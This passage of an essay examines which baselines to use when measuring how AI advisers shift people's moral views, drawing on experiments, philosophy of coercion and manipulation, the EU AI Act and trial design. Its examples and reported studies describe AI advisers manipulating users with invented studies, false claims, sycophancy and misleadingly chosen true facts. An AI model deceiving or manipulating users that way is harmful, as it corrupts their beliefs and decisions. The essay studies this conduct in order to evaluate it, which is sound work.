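Reflection changed people's answers, but the answers still depended on question order. This should worry a critic who wants to use reflection as a baseline, because two equally careful studies could estimate different reflective conclusions just by asking the questions in a different order. If reflection had changed nothing, leaving it out would at least have been harmless.

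The experiment covers only a minute or two of reflection, and the puzzles are artificial. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that the very best experts would resist such effects, though they found no evidence of it. The philosopher Miguel Egler and a co-author argue that recent experiments support at least one case in which expertise protects philosophers' intuitions. Until someone tests longer reflection, it is sensible to randomize the order and wording and report the range of answers.

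### Time to think, with and without an AI

The most direct way to estimate what people would conclude on reflection is to give some of them time to reflect. Li and colleagues did this with 1,173 Americans, who each considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work in order to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

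Everyone read a short neutral introduction and rated the policy on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, a control group watched an unrelated video. A second group wrote down their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. A third group discussed the same points with an AI instructed to stay neutral and help them examine their own thinking. All participants then rated the policy again, discussed it by text in groups of three, and rated it a final time.

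| First seven minutes | Changed their rating before the discussion | Average change before the discussion | Average change by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant video | 17.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Written reflection | 23.0% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Reflection with an AI | 30.1% | 0.42 | 0.73 |

The averages count changes in either direction. More than a sixth of the people who only watched a video changed their rating, so most of the changes in the writing group would probably have happened anyway. Seven minutes of unaided reflection had rather little effect, and reflection with an AI had more, even though the AI had instructions not to argue for anything.

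By the end, the three groups had changed by similar amounts and in similar directions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI does not systematically steer people. But before the group discussion, the AI group had changed more than the others, and the discussion may have removed that difference. Most people who consult a chatbot stop at that earlier point and don't go on to a structured discussion with two strangers.

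The trial offers another explanation for the spread of views in DeliberationBench. Written reflection left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did, by 0.14 standard deviations, while group discussion brought the most extreme members of each group closer together in all three conditions. Li and colleagues did not adjust the reflection result for multiple comparisons, so it may be a fluke. If it is real, thinking alone and talking in a group affect disagreement in opposite ways. AI conversations may then have failed to reduce disagreement because people have them alone, whether or not the chatbot flatters them. A critic would also have to decide whether the reflective conclusion is the one people reach alone or the one they reach in a group.

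Other trials concern personal decisions. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an experiment in which people first wrote down their thoughts about an important decision without help, and talked to an AI only when they had nothing more to add. This order is useful for measuring the effect of advice because researchers can record a person's own thinking before the AI can affect it. But participants did not have to reach a decision, and the researchers measured how helpful participants found the AI, so the experiment provides no conclusions to compare.

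*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) discusses a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some answered a fixed series of written questions, and others did the same activities in conversation with an AI based on GPT-4o. The AI group ended up less committed to their career plans. The AI may have helped people notice doubts they already had, or it may have talked them into new ones. Researchers who used these conversations to estimate what people really think about their careers would count the lower commitment as the result of reflection in either case.

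## What would have happened or what ought to happen

Each of the five baselines is either factual or moralised. A *factual baseline* describes what would have happened, and a *moralised baseline* describes what ought to have happened. No assistance and web search are factual. A control arm that searches the web, for example, shows where people actually end up. The reflective conclusion, a view that few people ever reach, is moralised. Its definition reads like a prediction, but someone chooses the conditions of the reflection because they are better than ordinary ones.

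A human expert can serve as either a factual or a moralised baseline. If a patient would otherwise have phoned a doctor, the factual baseline is the advice that doctor would have given, even if the doctor was tired and running late. The moralised baseline is the advice a good doctor should give. A differently tuned model can also serve as either. Last year's version of the adviser is a factual baseline if people would still be using it, while the even-handed version that the developer should have released is a moralised one. Two critics who both compare an adviser with "a doctor" may therefore disagree only because one means the actual doctor and the other means a good one.

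### Nozick on threats and offers

The distinction comes from a debate about coercion, which the philosopher Robert Nozick opened in a 1969 essay. Threats usually coerce people and offers usually don't, but both can take the form "I will bring about this consequence if, and only if, you do this." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out that "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

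A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse for her than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. Someone who keeps her valuables normally comes to no harm, so the robber's proposal to hurt her if she keeps them is a threat. Someone who doesn't pay for a holiday normally doesn't get one, so the travel agent's proposal is an offer.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". These words can refer to what would happen or to what ought to happen. A teacher can expect pupils to be late, as a prediction, and expect them to be on time, as a demand. The choice of sense usually makes no difference. Robbery, for example, is both unusual and wrong, so it departs from the baseline in either sense.

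In Nozick's best-known example, it matters whether the baseline is what would have happened or what ought to happen. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to the slave's behavior. One day he tells the slave that he will skip the next morning's beating if and only if the slave does A now.

| Baseline | At the baseline | If the slave refuses | The proposal is |
|---|---|---|---|
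| What normally happens | A beating | A beating | An offer |
| What ought to happen | No beating | A beating | A threat |

The owner's words and the slave's choice are the same in both rows. Most people would say that a slave who does A to escape the beating acts under threat, which favours the moralised baseline. As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers a morning without a beating, so the moralised baseline applies here, though on Nozick's view it does not always apply.

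### The same structure in advice

In an invented town, the only news site publishes false stories about crimes by refugees. Its readers rate the statement "Refugees have made this town dangerous" at 80 out of 100 on average. A new AI adviser repeats only some of the false stories, and people who use it instead of the site average 60. People who saw accurate crime figures would average 30.

The adviser left people's mistaken belief 20 points lower than it would otherwise have been, but 30 points higher than if they had received accurate information. Both figures are correct, but a developer who published only the first would be taking credit for giving people less falsehood than their usual sources would have, much as the owner might take credit for skipping a beating. A factual baseline is least suitable as a standard where the usual sources are bad.

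Everyone agrees that a morning without a beating is better than one with it, and in the invented town we can settle the matter almost as well with the crime figures. But on a contested moral question, a critic who uses a moralised baseline also has to defend it.

One way to reduce this difficulty is to base the baseline on how an adviser ought to treat people, not on what they ought to conclude. Alan Wertheimer, who defends a moralised account of coercion, holds that a threat proposes to leave someone worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights. An adviser's users plausibly have a right to accurate claims, and to know if a meat company is paying for the answers. The baseline would then be the view they would hold after talking to an adviser that respected those rights. A vegetarian and a pig farmer could both accept this baseline, although they would still argue over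 which considerations a fair adviser must mention.

Nozick's solution, using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, works less well for advice than for slavery. Michael Gorr argued that if the recipient's preferences matter when the two baselines differ, they should matter in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so by Gorr's rule a company that cuts off people who don't pay would be coercing them. Similarly, a person who prefers flattery could make a flattering adviser the baseline, and an honest one would then count as steering them. Such people may not be rare, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the sycophantic model.

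### What to take away

Some philosophers have looked for a baseline that gives the right answer about the slave without any moral premise. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, Harry Frankfurt objected that expectations make an unstable baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they were, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative is the "subtraction baseline", which leaves out the proposer's contribution. Without the slave owner, nobody would beat the slave, so the owner's proposal is a threat. The merchant's higher-priced goods are still an offer, because customers would have no goods without him.

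The obvious baseline for an AI adviser removes only the adviser, leaving people with no assistance or, if they would look elsewhere, with web search. But the developer may also have affected those alternatives. David Zimmerman imagined a destitute person on an island who accepts work for a pittance. The wage is better than nothing, but the employer has been stopping the islanders from building boats, so Zimmerman compares the offer with what the person could have had without that interference.

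Suppose that an AI company's news summaries draw so many readers away from local newspapers that the newspapers close. A researcher then finds that the company's adviser leaves people better informed than the remaining sources do. Zimmerman's reasoning suggests comparing this result with how well informed people would be if the newspapers had survived. That comparison requires no view about which opinions are correct, but it does require a long and uncertain account of what the company caused, and no control arm can recreate the closed newspapers.

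A neutral baseline also avoids circular reasoning. If "steering" meant moving people away from where they ought to be, saying that an adviser did wrong because it steered them would explain nothing. Kiener reports that critics of moralised accounts of coercion raise this objection, and that they also point out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" may be acting rightly but is still coercing someone. Similarly, an adviser that lies to talk a teenager out of joining a violent gang may do the right thing, but it has still lied to him.

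Defenders of moralised accounts reply that neutral ones miss an obvious difference. An employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercing an employee, while one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is not, although both threaten the same loss. For advice, researchers can avoid much of this dispute by measuring the size of an effect against a factual baseline and arguing separately for the standard by which they judge it. The circularity arises only when they use a single number both to measure the effect and to judge it.

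### Judging the means instead of the result

All of these comparisons are based on where a person ends up. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts of coercion "coercee-focused" if they explain it by how the victim's situation changes. An account can instead focus on what the coercer does. Many philosophers who write about manipulation similarly focus on what the manipulator does. If they are right, we cannot tell by comparing outcomes whether an adviser's influence was acceptable.

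Their case rests on examples like this one. People who get no advice rate "eating meat is wrong" at 40, and users of two different advisers both end up at 55. The first adviser accurately describes how farmers keep pigs. The second cites a study that doesn't exist and falsely tells each user that most people their age have given up meat. Both advisers have an effect of 15 points relative to no assistance. Their effects are also equal to each other when measured against search, an expert, another model or the average reflective conclusion, so a critic would have to read the transcripts to tell the advisers apart.

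Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the second adviser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several answers. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people without their awareness and "in a way they couldn't easily become aware of". The user knows that the second adviser is giving reasons, but not that one of them is fabricated.

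Robert Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if the person dwells on something that matters less to their choice. By this account, an adviser can manipulate a user without saying anything untrue, for example by keeping them thinking about one repulsive photograph when they asked about the price of meat.

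Both accounts were written about people, who have intentions. Noggle speaks of an attempt, and one version of his view depends on what the manipulator regards as a bad reason, so it is awkward to apply to a language model. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, avoid this problem by defining manipulative *outputs*, which an evaluator can identify without knowing what, if anything, the model intended. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

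El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the *process* of persuasion from harm in its *outcome*. Someone might respectfully use good arguments to persuade a person to give a child a nutritious meal, with terrible results because neither knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation, by contrast, is commonly thought to be a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against an act even when other considerations outweigh it.

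### Where tests of the means struggle

None of the definitions covers everything people call manipulation. Guilt trips and nagging are not hidden, and nagging need not involve trickery. An AI companion that sulked whenever a user disagreed with it would hide nothing and state nothing false. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery view the most influential account but argues it fails. One could define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but it would then be unclear what the two have in common.

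Honest and manipulative persuasion can also occur in the same conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames the client about their body. A single label for the conversation would be misleading, so an evaluator would do better to label each message.

A harder problem is that an adviser cannot avoid influencing people in ways that have nothing to do with reasons. Patients seem more willing to have an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die, and a surgeon has to mention one figure first. An adviser likewise has to raise some consideration first, and for people like Nadia the order can decide the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on manipulation argues that an unavoidable influence can still be manipulative. Its example is a man on his way to a job interview in a packed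 subway carriage. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. By the same reasoning, an adviser does wrong if it picks the starting point that will produce the conclusion it is pushing.

The experimental evidence can look much better when we judge an AI's influence by its means rather than by the size of its effect. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, calls the levers experiments and the election experiments by Lin and colleagues good news, because the AIs persuaded people mainly with evidence and arguments and gained little from psychological tricks. If that is right, a 10-point effect may mostly show that people respond to reasons.

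Stafford is right about what the AIs were doing, but whether it was rational persuasion depends on the quality of the evidence. Instructions to supply facts made one version of GPT-4o less accurate. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, misrepresenting information is a manipulative technique, even if the result resembles an argument. Stafford expects people to stop trusting models that mislead them. They may do so when they discover the errors, but they may never learn that a claim about a distant policy was false.

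### Did the trick matter?

The main reply to these philosophers is that examining an adviser's means cannot show what effect they had. An adviser might tell a lie that nobody believes, or one that supports a conclusion the user was about to reach anyway. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, himself describes manipulation as getting people to do something they were "not initially inclined to do", which is a comparison with a starting point.

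The same issue arises in work on coercion, where most writers think that coercion has to succeed. In Kiener's example, a robbery victim believes that the gun is a fake but hands over the money out of pity for the robber. On the majority view he did not coerce her, because the threat wasn't why she gave him the money. Others reply that success may depend on something as trivial as the victim's mood, and that we should judge the robber by what he did.

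Frankfurt's idea of subtraction is useful here, because researchers can take away the trick and leave the rest of the adviser in place. The effect of the trick is

E[Y(adviser with the trick)] − E[Y(same adviser without it)]

In the example about meat, the deceptive adviser left people at 55. If a version without the made-up study and the false claim about other people leaves them at 52, the deception contributed 3 of the 15 points. If it leaves them at 58, the adviser would have been more persuasive without the deception, probably because users found it off-putting. This comparison is a tuned-model contrast whose reference model is the honest version, which users had a right to. The baseline is moralised because researchers use a moral judgement to decide what to remove, but they can still measure it with a randomised experiment.

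According to Stafford, telling the models in the levers experiments to be as persuasive as possible regardless of the truth did not make them more persuasive. By an outcome test, that instruction did no detectable harm. Someone who judges the means would still object, with good reason, to an adviser that follows it, because its users would have more false beliefs about the subject even if their overall opinion was the same.

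A trick can also seem to matter when it makes no difference to the conclusion. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulation includes getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. If an adviser turns a user against eating meat by citing a made-up study, when the facts would also have persuaded her, she ends up with the opinion an honest adviser would have given her. But she will defend it with the study, and may abandon it when she learns the study is fake.

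### How European law combines the two

Lawmakers in the European Union have written both kinds of test into a single rule. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 version with the same main elements as the final text. The ban has four parts:

* **The technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
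* **The impairment.** The technique distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
* **The difference it makes.** People take a decision that they "would not have otherwise taken".
* **The harm.** The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is likely to.

The first two conditions concern the means of influence. The third is a comparison with a factual baseline, and the fourth requires a judgement about which outcomes are bad. An adviser that invents a study to talk a patient out of taking heart medicine probably meets all four. If it instead persuades the patient with accurate information about side effects, it doesn't meet the first condition, however large its influence. If it invents the study but the patient had already thrown the pills away, it doesn't meet the third.

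In the phrase "would not have otherwise taken", "otherwise" could mean without the AI or without the technique. The second reading fits the rest of the article better, because the impairment has to cause the decision. It would prevent a company from defending a deceptive adviser by showing that users would have found the same falsehood through a search engine, which the first reading might allow.

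The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets it. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes a draft that appeared two days after the ban took effect, and the final version is dated 29 July 2025. The guidelines, meant for the authorities that enforce the Act and for companies that develop or use AI, treat open, accurate persuasion as lawful. As Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, they are not binding, so a court could interpret the ban differently.

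Much of the article's wording resembles older consumer law. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a business acts unfairly if it falls short of professional diligence and its conduct is likely to make the average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken. The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If a practice is aimed at a vulnerable group, such as children, the standard is an average member of that group.

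The directive leaves national courts to judge how this consumer would typically react, so they need not commission an experiment or treat the consumer as a statistical average. If a survey found that 30% of users believed a chatbot's vague claim that doctors "trust" a vitamin pill, a court could still decide that a reasonably observant person would not have believed it. The test therefore mixes the two kinds of baseline, because it predicts the decision of someone as careful as we can reasonably expect consumers to be, and that level of care is partly a moral standard. An experiment on AI advisers averages over everyone who took part, including careless people, so it could easily give a different answer.

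Neither law requires anyone to decide whether eating meat is wrong, which makes this approach attractive for contested moral questions. But neither covers most moral advice, because the directive applies only to decisions about buying things and the AI Act applies only where there is significant harm. An adviser that used made-up studies to change thousands of people's opinions about meat might break neither law, since changing an opinion isn't a buying decision and people disagree about whether the change was harmful.

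### Four cases

A woman rates "eating meat is wrong" at 45 but would rate it at 70 after careful reflection. The table shows four conversations she could have with an adviser.

| | Towards 70 | Away from 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest means** | An accurate account of how farmers keep pigs takes her to 60. By either standard, this is help. | An accurate account of what local farmers would lose takes her to 30. This is steering by the reflective conclusion, but the means are acceptable. |
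| **Deceptive means** | A made-up study of pigs' intelligence takes her to 60. This is help by the reflective conclusion, but steering by the means. | A false claim that pigs feel no pain takes her to 30. By either standard, this is steering. |

The honest conversation that takes her to 30 is probably the less worrying of the two mixed cases. She has heard a true but incomplete story, and another conversation could supply the rest. After the made-up study, she is closer to where reflection would take her but less able to reflect well, because she now has a false belief.

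Real conversations don't always fit one row. When told to be accurate, some of the AIs that promoted conspiracy theories did so with true facts chosen to mislead. The columns are even less reliable. If this woman, like Nadia, could end up at either 85 or 20, all four conversations move her towards one endpoint and away from the other, although the made-up study would still be a deception.

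## Which alternative is realistic, and for whom

People who agree to compare an AI adviser with what would have happened without it can still disagree about what that is, because it differs from person to person. Without the adviser, one person wondering whether it is wrong to eat meat would search the web, another would ask a friend who farms pigs, and a third would let the matter drop. Because their alternatives differ, the adviser affects each of them differently. An experiment that reports one average for all three mixes these effects together.

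Economists have dealt with the same problem in a quite different setting, a preschool programme for poor children.

### The Head Start experiment

Head Start is a US federal programme that offers free preschool to disadvantaged three- and four-year-olds. In 2002 a large experiment, the Head Start Impact Study, gave out places by lottery. Children who won an offer did somewhat better on tests in the first year, but the advantage soon faded, and many commentators concluded that the programme was ineffective.

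Kline and Walters (2016), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, looked at what the other children were doing instead. About a third of them were attending other preschools, many of which also received public money. Kline and Walters give these figures for the first year:

| Type of care | Children without an offer | Children with an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Head Start | 13.6% | 82.2% |
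| Another preschool | 31.5% | 8.3% |
| Home | 55.0% | 9.5% |

The offer therefore drew 23.2% of children out of other preschools and 45.5% out of home care. Of the children who joined Head Start because of the offer, 34% would otherwise have gone to another preschool. Joining raised these children's test scores by an average of 0.247 standard deviations, relative to whatever care they would have had. If s is the share who would have gone to another preschool, this average is

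s × (effect relative to other preschools) + (1 − s) × (effect relative to home care)

Kline and Walters estimate the effect relative to home care at 0.370 and the effect relative to other preschools at −0.093, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With s at 0.34, the formula gives about 0.21, close to the experiment's 0.247. Head Start seems to have helped children who would have stayed at home a lot, and children who would have gone to another preschool little or not at all. Older studies mostly compared Head Start with home care, which may be one reason they found larger effects.

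The separate effects relative to home care and to other preschools are less certain than the average effect because, as *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) points out, researchers cannot directly observe where a child in Head Start would otherwise have been. Kline and Walters inferred it with a statistical model, which assumes that families' unobserved reasons for choosing a preschool are related to test scores in the same way across groups. They report that Feller and colleagues, using other assumptions, put the effect relative to home care at only 0.21 but also found little effect relative to other preschools.

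The alternative affects the programme's cost as well as its benefit, because the government saves money when a child leaves another subsidised preschool for Head Start. Kline and Walters project that an extra public dollar spent on Head Start adds $1.10 to children's after-tax lifetime earnings if places in other preschools cost the government nothing. The figure rises to $1.84 under Kline and Walters's preferred assumption, that those places cost the government three quarters as much as Head Start places.

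They also argue that the children in other preschools are not a flaw in the experiment. A government deciding whether to offer more places needs the effect relative to what families would actually do otherwise, as long as the new families resemble those in the experiment. It would need the two separate effects only if it planned to attract different families, for example by running buses to areas with no other preschool.

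### The same mixture in advice

In the invented example about duties to future people, the adviser's effect was 15 points relative to no assistance, 3 relative to web search and 0 relative to a human expert. The table applies these figures to two groups of users.

| Group | Would do nothing | Would search | Would ask an expert | Effect relative to what they would have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
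| People who came across the question by chance | 80% | 20% | 0% | 12.6 |
| Students writing an essay on it | 10% | 70% | 20% | 3.6 |

The adviser is the same in both rows, but its effect is more than three times as large for the first group. A developer who tested it only on students would underestimate its influence on everyone else.

The calculation assumes that each source of advice influences everyone equally, which is unlikely. Kline and Walters found that children whose families were less likely to choose Head Start gained more from it. Likewise, people who would never search for moral arguments may react more strongly when they encounter them, or may not care enough to react at all. Researchers should therefore count how many people have each alternative and estimate the effects separately for each group.

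Some alternatives also have a queue. If other preschools are full, a child who leaves one for Head Start frees a place for a child who is at home. A patient who consults an AI instead of a busy doctor frees an appointment, and the doctor may then influence someone who would otherwise have had no advice. An experiment that follows only the AI's users will not measure that effect on other people. Search engines have no queue, so the problem arises mainly when the alternative is a person.

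### Using several controls in one trial

A trial with an AI arm, a search arm and an unassisted arm can divide the AI's total effect (say, 15) into the effect of search (12) and what the AI adds beyond search (3). All three figures must come from the same trial, because subtracting one study's 12 from another study's 15 could give a misleading 3 if the participants, questions or dates differed.

The two parts also share an error. If the search arm finishes 2 points too high by chance, the trial will show 15 = 1 + 14. The total is still correct, but the AI seems to add almost nothing.

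Guarding against such accidents takes a lot of people when the difference is small. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, gives a rough rule for the number needed in each arm:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the difference to be detected. With n people per arm, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level. The table uses σ = 20 points.

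| Comparison | Difference | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser and no assistance | 15 | 28 |
| Web search and no assistance | 12 | 44 |
| AI adviser and differently tuned model | 8 | 100 |
| AI adviser and web search | 3 | 711 |

Detecting a difference a quarter as large requires 16 times as many people. Researchers who recruited 44 people per arm could probably detect the effect of search, but their 95% interval for what the AI adds to it would extend about 8 points on either side of the estimate. They could truthfully report "no significant difference between AI and search" from a trial that had little chance of finding one.

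Collecting a first rating that has a correlation of 0.8 with the second, and adjusting for it, removes 64% of the variance and reduces the number of people needed per arm from 711 to 256. Stricter standards of evidence require more people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. Even at 0.01, Lehr replaces the 16 in the formula with 23.5, which raises the unadjusted sample from 711 to about 1,044 per arm.

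The adviser and the human expert in the example have the same influence, so no number of people would be enough to detect a difference between them. Researchers would have to test for equivalence instead.

### When people choose their own tool

Outside experiments, people pick their own sources of advice, so those who choose a chatbot probably already differ from those who choose something else. Comparing the two groups could mistake these differences for the chatbot's influence. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a trial in which 101 doctors wrote management plans for six cases each, some with AI assistance. The researchers also compared the plans by whether the doctor had actually used the AI, but they treat that comparison as exploratory and non-causal because use might depend on the doctor's skill or the difficulty of the case. Similarly, people who take a moral problem to a chatbot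 may be lonelier or less sure of their views than people who ask a friend.

Random assignment solves this problem but changes what the researchers are estimating. Suppose half the population likes chatbots and shifts its views by 20 points after using one, while the other half dislikes them and shifts by only 4. A trial that assigns everyone at random will find an average effect of 12 points. If only the people who like chatbots use them in ordinary life, the effect on actual users is 20 points and the population's average view shifts by 10. All three figures are correct, but a newspaper could easily report the 12 as the effect on users.

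Some trials give people with strong preferences the option they want and randomise the rest. This makes recruitment easier, but the estimate applies only to people with mild preferences, as *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) notes. The comparison would then leave out the keenest chatbot users, who may be the most influenced.

It is better to ask people what information they want and then assign it at random, regardless of their answers. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants said which Covid-19 vaccines they wanted to read about and, in one arm, received information about three picked at random. Among people equally interested in a vaccine, the researchers could then compare those who had read about it with those who had not, which separates the effect of the information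 from the effect of wanting it.

Participants can still ignore their assignment. Someone in the search arm may open a chatbot, and someone in the unassisted arm may start searching. Kaji (2026), in *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs*, proves that with three or more arms, an ordinary trial often cannot isolate the effect of one option relative to another for any fixed group of people, even under fairly strong assumptions about how participants depart from their assignments.

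Kaji's solution also begins by asking people for their favourite option. The lottery then gives each person a better chance of getting the option they named, so they have a reason to answer honestly. Anyone who refuses their assigned option gets their favourite. If everyone ends up with either their assigned option or their favourite, researchers can estimate the chatbot's effect relative to search for people who named the chatbot, at least those who would accept search.

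Kaji also shows that no such lottery can give people a strict incentive to reveal their second choice honestly. That is a drawback for studying advice, because if someone's favourite is the AI, their second choice is the next-best alternative. A simpler way to find that alternative is to withhold the AI from a random group, let them use anything else, and record what they do.

### Baselines that move

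A control group's alternatives can change during a study. In the Head Start lottery, 15% of the three-year-olds who did not get an offer attended the programme anyway in the first year and 49% in the second, mainly because their families applied again. Kline and Walters estimate that, without an offer, 28% of the children whose attendance still depended on one would have been in another preschool in the first year and 72% in the second. So although the two groups of children stayed the same, by the second year the study was mostly comparing Head Start with other preschools.

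AI advice can reach people in a control group even if they never use a chatbot. They may read an AI summary above their search results, see a doctor who has consulted a chatbot, or talk to a friend who repeats a chatbot's advice. If 30% of the control group get advice equivalent to the adviser's, a true effect of 15 points will appear as 10.5, and researchers will need about twice as many people to detect it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unsanctioned AI use among the threats to a control group. It also notes that many thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities don't specify whether the humans in the comparison have AI help.

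People may also refuse to go without AI, as METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports from an experiment on programmers. An earlier METR study had found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower. In August 2025 METR began a second study, in which 57 developers submitted tasks from their own projects and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI allowed. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

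In METR's new estimates, AI reduced task time by 18% among returning developers and 4% among new ones, but neither reduction was distinguishable from zero. METR thinks these estimates probably understate the benefit, because the missing people and tasks were those for which AI helped most. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also contributed to the refusals.

A trial of moral advice would avoid part of this problem, since researchers can choose the questions and only need to keep people away from AI for a few minutes. But people who never make a decision without consulting a chatbot might still decline to join, and the chatbot may have influenced their views the most.

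Past use is harder to deal with, because someone who has discussed ethics with a chatbot for two years is still influenced by those conversations during fifteen minutes in an unassisted arm. The trial can show what one more conversation does to that person but not what the two years did. Once nearly everyone has such a history, directly or through other people, researchers will still be able to compare one AI model with another, or continued use with a short break, but they will have no group that shows what people would think without AI. To estimate the total influence of AI advice, they would need to start before then, and the remaining non-users are probably already unusual in other ways.

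### Matching the baseline to the decision

The right comparison depends on what someone is able to change.

| Decision | Most useful baseline |
|---|---|
| Whether a company should release a model | What its likely users would use instead, in realistic proportions |
| Whether a regulator should allow chatbots to give a kind of advice | The sources people would use if no chatbot gave it |
| How to tune a model | The other version the developer could release, plus an arm without AI |
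| Whether to ban a practice, such as inventing studies | The same adviser without the practice |
| Whether to rely on a model for moral questions | The people one would otherwise ask, and one's own conclusions after longer thought |

For a company releasing a new model, the realistic alternative is increasingly another company's chatbot, so the release may change people's views very little. If every company uses this baseline, each can correctly report a small effect even though chatbots as a whole have a large one. A regulator making decisions about all chatbots therefore needs a different baseline.

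For tuning, the arm without AI is there to catch influence that both versions share.

Relying on an AI for moral questions is the hardest case, because a comparison with other sources shows only how the AI's influence differs from theirs. Someone who trusts their priest's judgement may want an AI that leads them to similar conclusions, while someone who distrusts it may not. An average effect is also a poor guide to how the AI affects one individual. A person could learn more by thinking about the problem and writing down a view before asking the AI, then checking a few days later whether its reasons still seem good.

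### Who gains from each choice

A developer accused of influencing people too much benefits from a control that is also influential, while a critic benefits from a control with no advice. In the invented example, without falsifying anything, the developer could compare the adviser with the human expert and report an effect of zero, and the critic could compare it with no advice and report an effect of 15.

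Their interests reverse when the influence is a selling point. A company that sells a chatbot for correcting false beliefs would rather compare it with an unrelated chat than with a good leaflet, while a sceptic would prefer the leaflet. To judge which way a study's choice of baseline leans, readers therefore need to know what its sponsor hoped to show.

Researchers are most tempted to choose a favourable baseline when they have several control arms and can decide which to emphasise after seeing the results. With four controls, the chance that at least one comparison reaches significance at the 5% level could be as high as 19%, even if the AI had no effect relative to any of them.

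Researchers can limit this by publicly registering the main baseline before they collect data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. The control group had internet access, and the researchers registered the trial before participants started. They registered the statistical plan later, but before they knew which results belonged to which group.

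Registering the baseline lets readers see that researchers chose it before they had results, though they could still have chosen a flattering one. Registration is more useful if researchers also explain why the baseline is realistic for the people they are studying. If the baseline is web search, the plan should name the search engine and say whether it shows AI summaries. The plan should also give the smallest difference that would matter and commit the researchers to reporting every arm of the study.

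### A trial that could settle more

No experiment described so far includes all five baselines. A trial that did could begin by asking people to rate a moral statement, such as "eating meat is wrong", and to say which source of advice they would prefer and what they would use if AI were unavailable. It would then randomly assign them to seven arms:

* thinking and writing about the question alone
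* searching the web, with AI summaries turned off
* talking to a human adviser who has instructions to advise, not to persuade
* using whatever they normally would, except AI
* talking to the AI adviser
* talking to a differently tuned version of it
* reflecting for several hours on balanced material, with half the group starting from each side of the argument

All participants would rate the statement again afterwards and a month later. The arm with a free choice of sources would show the adviser's effect relative to people's real alternatives, and the arms with a fixed source would help explain that effect. Comparing the two halves of the reflection arm would show whether researchers can report a single reflective conclusion or only a range.

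With 711 people per arm, the trial would need about 5,000 participants, fewer than the 6,923 in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments. The human advisers would also be affordable, since 711 conversations of 14 minutes would cost about £23,000 at the £140 an hour that the professional canvassers received.

That would be enough to detect a 3-point difference on average, but not within small groups. If one participant in ten would otherwise have asked a priest, detecting the same difference among those people would take about 7,100 participants in each arm. A separate trial in churches, with priests as the human advisers, would be cheaper.
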